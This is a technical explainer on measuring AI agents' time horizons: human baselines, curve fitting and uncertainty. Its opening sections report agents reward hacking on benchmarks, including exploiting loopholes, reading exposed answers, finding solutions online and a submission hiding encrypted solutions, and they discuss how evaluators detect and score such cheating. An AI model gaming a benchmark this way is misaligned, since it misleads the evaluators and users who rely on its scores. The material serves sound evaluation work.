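METR doesn't consider any of these three ways of scoring runs with cheating robust. Counting them as failures is the most cautious, but it may understate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, and it probably also biases the result upwards if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can obtain a passing score, which is not what most readers want to know. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

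METR thinks the wording of the scaffold's prompts and of the task instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so instructions should state clearly which methods are not allowed.

#### What audits have found

Several 2026 audits found that many agent benchmarks are easy to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated audit of ten popular agent benchmarks. The audit found working exploits in all ten and got nearly perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. Bercovich cites an audit of five public terminal benchmarks in which more than 15% of the tasks were open to reward hacking.

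These audits show how much an agent could cheat if it tried hard, and most agents don't try that hard. But agents do cheat in ordinary runs. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants opportunities to cheat in ten categories, found that cheating is common among current agents. A low score on it shows only that an agent didn't take those particular opportunities.

Developers can reduce the problem in their own results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models from the company Poolside, says that all four agentic benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree. Some containers exposed the answers, and in other cases agents could find solutions on the web. The developers removed the exposed answers, had a model check every run for these forms of cheating, and reviewed runs by hand. They found no significant cheating, but the check covered only forms they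 already knew about, and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* warns that automated detectors are unreliable.

The people who submit agents can cheat, as well as the agents themselves. Terminal-Bench found one submitted agent that contained encrypted solutions and removed it from the leaderboard. It checks automatically for altered settings but also relies on outsiders to spot cheating, which they can do only if they can read the logs of the runs.

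### What a report should state

Two scores are comparable only if a reader can tell what differed between the runs. A report should therefore state:

- the benchmark's version, and any tasks the evaluator changed or left out
- the exact model, its reasoning effort and the maximum length of its replies
- the scaffold and its version, any changes to it, and how the evaluator chose it
- the time and token limits, and how many runs reached them
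- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processors, and the system that ran the containers
- what the agent could reach over the network
- the number of attempts per task, how the evaluator combined them, and the margin of error
- whether a task earned partial credit, and how the evaluator calculated it
- how many runs ended in harness errors, what counted as an error, which runs the evaluator repeated, and the score with and without the errors
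- how the evaluator looked for reward hacking, how many runs it affected, and the score under each reasonable way of counting them
- where to find the full record of each run, or the reason for keeping it private

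## Measuring how long a task is

Evaluators can measure a task's length quickly by counting the commands in the reference solution or the turns or tokens an agent uses. Asking an expert to estimate how long a person would need takes more effort, and timing people as they do the task takes far more. METR uses timed human attempts, which researchers call baselines, where it can, because the easier measures can be badly wrong.

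### Commands in the reference solution

Chu and colleagues count commands to describe how complex TerminalWorld's tasks are. The count leaves out reading, thinking and waiting, which take up most of a person's time on many tasks. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, mentions fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as a job that takes an expert several hours. A reference solution might apply the fix with a single command, because the person writing it already knows the answer.

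A task with a long solution can also be quick to do. Suppose a task asks for forty folders with names from a list, and its author wrote a solution with a separate `mkdir` command for each one. A person could instead paste the list into a short loop and finish in two minutes.

Command counts don't predict agents' success well either. In the Verified subset, reference solutions average 16.7 commands for building and testing software and 13.3 for scripting and automation. Yet agents' pass rate was about twice as high on the building and testing tasks.

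### Agent turns and tokens

An agent's effort is a worse measure, because it depends on whether the agent succeeds. These are averages from Chu and colleagues' runs on the Verified subset:

| Model and scaffold | Turns, passes | Turns, failures | Tokens, passes | Tokens, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Terminus 2 | 7.9 | 24.1 | 76,000 | 1,068,000 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 32.4 | 26.6 | 464,000 | 416,000 |
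| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminus 2 | 12.0 | 25.0 | 139,000 | 481,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 22.7 | 20.7 | 417,000 | 403,000 |

Under the Terminus 2 scaffold, GPT-5.5 took three times as many turns and used 14 times as many tokens on failed attempts as on successful ones. An agent can stop once it finds the answer, but may keep trying until then. Across all eight models under Terminus 2, failed attempts used 3.3 times as many tokens on average as successful ones.

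Some of this difference could arise because the failed tasks really were longer. But when GPT-5.5 attempted the same 200 tasks with Codex CLI, its failed runs were slightly shorter than its successful ones, so task length alone can't explain both results.

Measuring length by turns would also make the analysis circular. An agent might attempt ten tasks that each take a person an hour, passing five in 8 turns each and failing the other five after 24 turns each. A graph of success against turns would show it completing every "short" task and no "long" ones, even though all ten are equally long. Turns and tokens are useful for estimating what an agent costs to run, but they don't measure task length.

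### Expert estimates

An expert's estimate is at least an estimate of how long a person would take. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues compared some of these estimates with how long people hired by METR took, and found that the annotators had underestimated the time most for the easiest tasks.

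An error like this can distort the measured rate of progress. Weaker models' time horizons fall among the easy tasks, so underestimating how long those tasks take makes these models look worse and later progress look faster. In the revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the time horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubles about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the low estimates may partly explain the difference.

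On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success rates. Price may therefore be a poor substitute for an estimate of a job's length, even though clients generally pay more for longer work. In a note on the limits of METR's method (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors says they don't know why there was no correlation.

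### METR's tasks and baselines

METR's original collection had about 170 tasks, mostly from three sources.

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from one minute to about 30 hours. An agent can solve all of them by editing text through a shell, so they are terminal tasks in the sense used here. METR aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest possible ones.
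- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each with a length of eight hours.
- METR wrote 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, called SWAA, because early models could do nothing longer.

Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
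| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

METR doesn't count repetition as length. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. By the same reasoning, counting errors by hand in seventy log files would take longer than in seven, but wouldn't be a longer task in METR's sense.

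#### How METR times people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to give them tasks that suit their skills.

For HCAST, METR asks the people attempting the tasks to finish as quickly as possible. It pays them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times, but encourages them to give up if they are unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. It also records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

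For RE-Bench, by contrast, METR fixed the length of every task at eight hours, and participants tried to get the best score they could. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to another benchmark, these participants could use language models. This help can't change the fixed task length, but it may raise the score an agent has to reach.

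For the original collection, METR used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. One very slow person affects this less than the ordinary average. Using the ordinary average would make METR's task lengths about 25% longer.

#### Tasks without a usable baseline

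Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examine METR's newer collection of 228 tasks. People typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people had succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate. In the original collection, it did this for only 21 of the 169 tasks (12%).

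METR's estimators use times from similar tasks and from trial runs that didn't follow the baseline rules. Before using the original collection of tasks, METR confirmed that at least one person had completed each one, though sometimes that person was a METR employee working under different conditions.

Estimates of task length are most common among the longest tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so they matter most for the strongest models.

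How long a task takes a human, even when measured well, is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. In the original collection, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

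### Newcomers and people who know the project

METR's participants usually start a task without knowing the code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using five real issues from one of METR's own repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the repository's maintainers did. At those ratios, a fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take a newcomer between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours.

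A maintainer may remember a similar bug, know where to look in the code, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. A newcomer has to find all this out or guess. The gap between them should be smaller on HCAST, because its tasks require little background knowledge. METR still thinks its human times are probably longer than experts would need for equivalent work in their own jobs.

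Three models also attempted the five issues. They did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Five issues is a tiny sample, but the result is plausible because an agent, like the contractors, starts without knowing the project. A newcomer's time is therefore the better scale for measuring agents. But a manager who wants to know how much staff time an agent could save needs the staff's own times, and the agent's horizon will be much shorter on that scale.

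METR's participants are probably more skilled than the average engineer, which makes the tasks look shorter, whereas unfamiliarity makes them look longer. Top engineers at AI companies would be faster still.

### Failed human attempts

In the original data, METR counted 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks as successful. It leaves the others out of its calculation because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

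Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth gives up after 180 minutes.

```
successes only:                  (40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3)       = 60 minutes
with the failure counted as 180: (40 × 60 × 90 × 180)^(1/4) = 79 minutes
```

METR would use 60 minutes. The 79-minute figure is also too short, because the fourth person would have needed more than 180 minutes. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can account for this by treating 180 minutes as a lower bound on that person's time. If we assume that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the typical time comes to about 87 minutes, 45% longer than METR's figure.

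Simply averaging in the time of every failed attempt would be a mistake. If the fourth person had stopped after 20 minutes because of a broken laptop, the second formula would give 46 minutes, because it would treat them as having finished faster than anyone else. Survival analysis would leave the estimated length at about 60 minutes, because knowing that someone needed more than 20 minutes adds almost no information.

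Survival analysis usually assumes that people who stop are otherwise like those who continue. But people often give up because they are stuck, and they might have needed far longer than the method predicts. Still, leaving out every failure probably makes tasks look too short, especially when nearly half of the attempts failed.

### How errors in human time affect the results

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data from late November 2026, is the best check on these problems. METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler instead allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the estimated times, then recalculated the time horizons and the doubling time (how long it takes for the horizon of new models to double).

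| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The 14% is small because random errors largely cancel. If one task's time is too long and another's is too short, a curve fitted to 228 tasks hardly moves. But an error that affects every task in the same direction doesn't cancel. If METR's participants were all much faster than the people an evaluator has in mind, a four-hour horizon could be about nine hours on that evaluator's scale. This example assumes that METR's times are wrong by a factor of 2.3, but ErnestScribbler didn't find that they are.

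If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. Suppose the best horizon rises from two hours to four, but every human time should have been 2.3 times longer. The horizon then actually rose from 4.6 hours to 9.2, which is still a doubling over the same period.

Only errors that change with task length can affect the doubling time. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks will look too short, and progress will look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error and asked METR for the data to do so. METR's note credits Tom Cunningham, who works there, with warning that errors in the estimates for long tasks could also mislead people about how much progress sped up in 2025.

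According to the note, the long-term trend is more reliable because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. That is a little over 13 doublings, so overestimating the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two would add only one more. If the horizon doubled only twice over some period, the same error could make it appear to have doubled three times. The human times are therefore good enough to show that horizons have grown quickly over several years, but much less reliable for judging whether growth changed in the past year.

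### Measuring length on a small budget

Few teams can time people for 2,529 hours. It would cost about $363,000 before any bonuses at $143.61 an hour, the rate Kwa and colleagues use for an expert's time.

A team with 60 tasks could ask an expert to estimate the length of each one, then time two people on each of 20 tasks chosen to cover the full range of lengths. If the attempts average 90 minutes, the timing takes 60 hours and costs about $8,600 at the same rate. The expert should make the estimates before seeing any of the times.

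The team can then use the 20 timed tasks to correct the other 40 estimates. If people took 1.5 times as long as the expert predicted, the team should multiply the remaining estimates by 1.5. It should also check whether the ratio differs between short and long tasks, because one correction for all lengths would be wrong if the expert was too optimistic only about short tasks, as with SWE-bench Verified.

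Timing more tasks is usually better than timing more people on each task. If one person's time is typically off by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of two people's times is off by a factor of about 1.8, and that of four people's times by about 1.5. Errors on different tasks also partly cancel when the team fits the curve. Two people per task are enough to estimate roughly how much people's times differ.

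A cheaper option is to ask a language model for the estimates, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* does. It found that a single curve fitted its data remarkably well, but that doesn't show the estimates are right, because doubling them all would double the horizons and leave the fit unchanged. Timing people on even a few tasks would help catch such an error.

Whichever method it uses, the team should report who did the timed tasks and how well they knew the systems involved. It should also report how many tasks have measured times, how many attempts failed, and the time horizon with and without those failures. To account for random error, it can recalculate the horizon many times, resampling both the human times and the tasks.

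Resampling can't detect an error shared by all the task times, so the team should report that possible error separately. Without evidence that the people it timed are typical, a factor of 2.3 in either direction is a reasonable range. A two-hour horizon could then be anything from about 52 minutes to 4.6 hours, and having only 60 tasks adds more uncertainty. This range doesn't apply to the ratio between two agents' horizons on the same tasks, because a shared error changes both horizons by the same factor.

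## Fitting success against task length to get a time horizon

Once every task has a human completion time, an evaluator can fit a curve to an agent's results and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. METR does this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, which keeps the calculation simple but also means that an agent's results on one-minute tasks can change an estimated horizon of twelve hours.

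### From a table of runs to a curve

METR starts with a table that has one row per attempt, giving the agent, the task, its human time and whether the agent passed. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold that counts as a pass. An invented extract for one agent, with the attempts at each task combined, might look like this:

| Task | Human time | Passes | Tasks in family | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
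| Count errors in logs | 5 minutes | 6 of 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Move a web server | 45 minutes | 4 of 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Repair a database | 3 hours | 2 of 6 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Speed up a program | 8 hours | 0 of 6 | 1 | 1.00 |

A family is a group of similar tasks, such as nine versions of a database problem. Nine versions provide more information than one, but less than nine unrelated tasks would. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so the database family counts three times as much as a standalone task. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

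METR then fits this formula to each agent's results:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)
```

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success (an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1). The number *a* is the log odds on a one-minute task, where log2(*t*) is zero. Each time the task length doubles, log2(*t*) goes up by one, so the log odds fall by *b* and the odds are multiplied by e^(−*b*). METR's version uses natural logarithms for time as well, so its slope is *b* divided by 0.693.

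A computer finds the *a* and *b* that make the agent's actual results most probable, which means maximising this sum over all its tasks:

```
weight × [ s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p) ]
```

In this sum, *s* is the share of attempts that the agent passed. The bracket becomes very negative when the curve gives the agent a high chance of passing a task that it always fails. If that chance is 90%, the bracket is −2.3, and if it is 99.9%, the bracket is −6.9. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore have a large effect on the curve.

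The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, rather than estimating it from the agents' results. This lets it fit each agent separately, so adding a new agent doesn't change the other agents' horizons.

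### The 50% and 80% horizons

At 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon follows directly:

```
0 = a − b × log2(t50)
t50 = 2^(a/b)
```

At 80%, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386:

```
1.386 = a − b × log2(t80)
log2(t80) = a/b − 1.386/b
t80 = t50 × 2^(−1.386/b)
```

The two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper. If *b* is 1.386, the 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.5, it is about a seventh. For any other success level, the logarithm of the odds at that level replaces 1.386.

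### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 and estimated its 50% horizon at 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that followed METR's results. These figures predate METR's larger task collection and a later correction to its method, so they serve here only as a historical example. They are enough to recover the whole curve:

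```
log2(137 / 25) = 2.454
b = 1.386 / 2.454 = 0.56
a = 0.56 × log2(137) = 4.0
```

Each doubling of the task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by e^(−0.56), or 0.57. For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.56 × log2(480 / 137) = −1.01
p = 1 / (1 + e^1.01) = 0.27
```

The same calculation gives these probabilities for other lengths:

| Human time | Predicted success |
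|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve falls gradually, so an agent doesn't suddenly start failing at its horizon. GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of tasks 3.5 times as long as its horizon and fail about a third of tasks less than half as long as its horizon. The last row is an extrapolation, because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours.

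#### The 99% horizon

At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and their logarithm is 4.595:

```
t99 = 137 × 2^(−4.595 / 0.56) = 0.46 minutes, or about 28 seconds
```

This figure is unreliable because it depends heavily on the slope, which METR's data do not determine precisely. According to tdko, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. If the 50% horizon stayed at 137 minutes, the ends of that interval would give 99% horizons of less than a second and about 12 minutes.

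The type of task also changes at about this length. Tasks under half a minute are METR's single-step tasks, and those over a minute are jobs that an agent has to carry out. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the two groups, which a smooth curve can't fit.

Faulty tasks would be an even bigger problem, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98% and no agent would have a 99% horizon. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even then, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three tasks in each range. METR has 228 tasks across all lengths and doesn't publish 99% horizons. Someone who needs an agent to complete half-hour jobs 99% of the time should test it on several hundred such jobs.

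### How easy tasks can distort a long horizon

When Barry wrote his note in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured, about 12 hours. He changed its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only add successes, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

This happened because the real agent sometimes failed tasks that should have been trivial. A steep curve would predict an almost certain pass on those tasks, so the fit would penalize it heavily for the failures. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, falling to 80% at a shorter task length but to 50% at a longer one. There are too few very long tasks to pull the long end of the curve down. Barry's change removed the failures on easy tasks, so the curve could be steeper.

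A mistake in METR's own analysis had a similar effect. Its software penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep a fit stable, but the penalty was strong enough to flatten every curve slightly. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One capped success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another minimised squared errors, which penalises confident mistakes less. The simplest averaged the success rates of all tasks within a factor of two of each length. (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests another model, in which an agent faces a constant risk of failure throughout a task.) Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

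Barry tested how well each curve predicted by removing one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curve without it, and predicting the agent's results on the removed tasks. The best method kept METR's formula but used the same slope for every agent. Estimating a separate slope for each agent apparently adds more noise than information, so an evaluator with several agents and a modest number of tasks should probably use a shared slope too.

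The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. For most models, leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench research problems, which are all public and which Opus 4.6 handled far better than its predecessor did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

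| Source of uncertainty | Typical effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the collection | Up to twice as long or half as long |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% shorter |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the horizon inside its published confidence interval. This is only partly reassuring, because the intervals are very wide and most of the changes shorten the horizon. Random errors in human task times also probably make the strongest models' horizons look longer than they are. METR's central estimates for those models are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least for tasks like its own.

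### Problems with the 80% horizon

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two curve parameters as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement of an agent's reliability. Doing better on very long tasks can flatten an agent's curve and shorten its 80% horizon, even if the agent does no worse on short tasks. In METR's note on limitations, Thomas Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for measuring higher success levels when there are enough tasks. He says METR hadn't used one partly because the 80% horizon had been an afterthought, and partly because METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

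Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, raised a different objection. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI models. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times longer. An "80% horizon" could therefore mean either of two things:

- the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty
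- the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task chosen at random

Suppose an agent attempts an easy, an average and a hard task of the same length, and the easy and hard ones differ from the average by the same amount on the logarithmic odds scale. Its chances might be:

| | Easy task | Average task | Hard task | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the 50% level | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| At the 80% level | 97% | 80% | 35% | 71% |

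The easy and hard tasks balance at 50%, but at 80% the easy task can add at most 20 points while the hard task takes away 45, so the agent would need shorter tasks to reach a mean of 80%. Moss found that this made the random-task horizon roughly ten times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss estimated about 21 minutes for average tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones.

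Moss first described METR's figure as the average-task kind. METR staff replied in the comments that it is closer to the random-task kind, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, and the variation in difficulty flattens the curve. Moss agreed that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition exactly.

A statistician who works with METR did a similar analysis and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had overestimated the variation in difficulty by including tasks whose human times were only rough estimates. Moss accepted that a proper answer would have to account for errors in the human times, and thought the public data were too limited to settle the question.

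METR's reply addresses the claim that it uses the wrong definition, but three serious analyses of similar data still gave very different 80% horizons. An evaluator who cares about reliability should check the agent's pass rate on tasks near the claimed 80% horizon. If the agent passes only 60% of them, the curve overstates the agent's success rate at that length.

### A curve that can bend

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their paper uses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, *f*:

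```
log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log2(t))
```

The curve *f* can bend but never fall, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. Each of the 26 models has its own *a*, but they all share the same *f* and *b*, so all their results help determine the curve's shape. Barry had tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but this didn't improve the predictions.

Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty. The time a human takes sets the expected difficulty, but a task can be easier or harder than that, and tasks in the same family tend to differ in the same direction. The model also allows repeated runs of the same task to agree more often than independent attempts would.

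#### Testing the predictions

To test the two versions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each version on four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for every group. For comparison, they used METR's formula with a shared slope, which had predicted better than METR's usual method on 11 of their 12 measures.

Those measures combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. One score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Another tests the 50% horizon by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones.

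Both versions of the flexible curve did better than the shared-slope formula on all 12 measures. This is good evidence for the flexible curve, because a more complicated fit can easily match old data better but predict new data worse. Much of the improvement, however, came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the change matters more for the history of AI progress than for current scores.

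#### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range the time a task takes a human is a weak predictor of how hard it is for an AI model.

Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If some tasks take longer only because they have more to read, the extra length might not make them harder for an agent.

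### Why equal multiples need not be equal gains

METR usually charts time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the first rise is much easier, because most of it lies on the flat stretch.

A hypothetical agent completes 53% of two-minute tasks and 47% of 30-minute tasks. If its success falls evenly between those lengths on a logarithmic scale, its horizon is about 8 minutes. A second agent that scores four points higher at every length completes 51% of the 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is just over 30 minutes. That is roughly four times as long, though the second agent is only slightly better.

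When the curve is steeper, multiplying the horizon by the same factor requires a much larger improvement in success rate. With GPT-5's slope of 0.56, quadrupling the horizon means raising success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 75%.

METR's published horizons partly avoid this problem because METR fits a straight line, which leaves out the bend. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version gives each model an ability score, the *a* in the formula. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's numbers may therefore be better measures of a model's ability than of the exact task length at which it succeeds half the time. There could be new flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths, and a straight line would hide those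 too.

#### Whether ability has a natural scale

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that the problem would remain even if the line were perfectly straight. Unlike time, ability at software work has no agreed unit, so an extra hour of horizon, or a doubling, may not always represent the same amount of ability. Lewis gives the example of a maths test, where someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

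Lewis shows that if AI progress were measured in minutes of time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything in AI before it. On METR's revised figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, and that gain of 426 minutes is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's entire horizon.

He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks become harder for them. Steady gains in ability would then make the horizon grow exponentially, so its logarithm would be the better scale. That logarithm also closely tracks a model's overall score on METR's tasks, and each 6 percentage points of score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. shash42 (2025) had similarly argued in *How to game the METR plot* that the horizon might add little to a plain accuracy score.

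Combining METR's single-step tasks with its longer ones could distort the scale further. Lewis thinks the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, so one slope can't fit both groups of tasks. This would explain the odd result of Barry's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, and perhaps some of the apparent speed-up in AI progress in 2024.

METR makes a more modest claim in its note on limitations, which describes the time horizon as a way to turn benchmark results and human times into an intuitive comparison with people. Lewis's argument doesn't undermine that use. A two-hour horizon gives someone who hasn't seen the tasks a rough idea of the work involved, while an accuracy of 60% tells them little. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and the shape of the growth curve depends on the choice of scale.

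### How to read a published horizon

METR first reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The central estimate means that the fitted curve predicts an average success rate of 50% on tasks like METR's that take a person about five hours. The agent will nearly always pass some of those tasks and nearly always fail others.

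METR calculates the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the results. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve to this new sample and records the horizon. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Resampling families matters because an agent's results on similar tasks tend to be correlated.

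The upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end is, because few tasks are long enough to show where a strong agent starts to fail. METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number to 31, which reduced the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. Kwa wrote about the original estimate that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

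The interval covers chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the agent's attempts. It doesn't cover uncertainty from the shape of the curve, errors in the human times or the treatment of cheating, so the full uncertainty is larger. It also doesn't show how the agent would do on other kinds of work.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better. As with pass rates, models that attempt the same tasks share part of the error, so their comparison is more precise than either figure alone. An evaluator comparing two models should use the same resampled tasks for both, calculate the ratio of their horizons for each resample, and report an interval for that ratio. Even so, Kwa advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

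The date when METR calculated a figure also matters, since the new tasks and the March 2026 correction changed the horizons of existing models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The most useful thing to report with any horizon is a chart of the agent's actual success rates at different task lengths, with the number of tasks at each length. If only a few tasks are close to the horizon in length, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

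## Why success falls on longer tasks

A fitted curve shows how quickly an agent's success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain the fall. One explanation is that each step carries some risk of a mistake, so a task with more steps gives the agent more chances to fail. Another is that a longer task is more likely to include something the agent can't do at all. A second attempt can help if the agent failed because of an unlucky mistake, but not if it lacks a necessary ability. Both explanations seem partly right, and recent experiments suggest that a step can also become harder just because it belongs to a longer task.

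### Terminal benchmarks with long tasks

Agents tend to score lower on terminal benchmarks with longer tasks. Bin and colleagues ran one agent setup on several benchmarks. It passed 52.6% of their Terminal-Bench tasks but only 23.8% of those from LongCLI-Bench, a benchmark of large programming projects. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average expert time of over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) for its own tasks and 207 minutes for those in Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the two benchmarks also differ in subject and in how their tasks were chosen, so length may explain only part of the gap.

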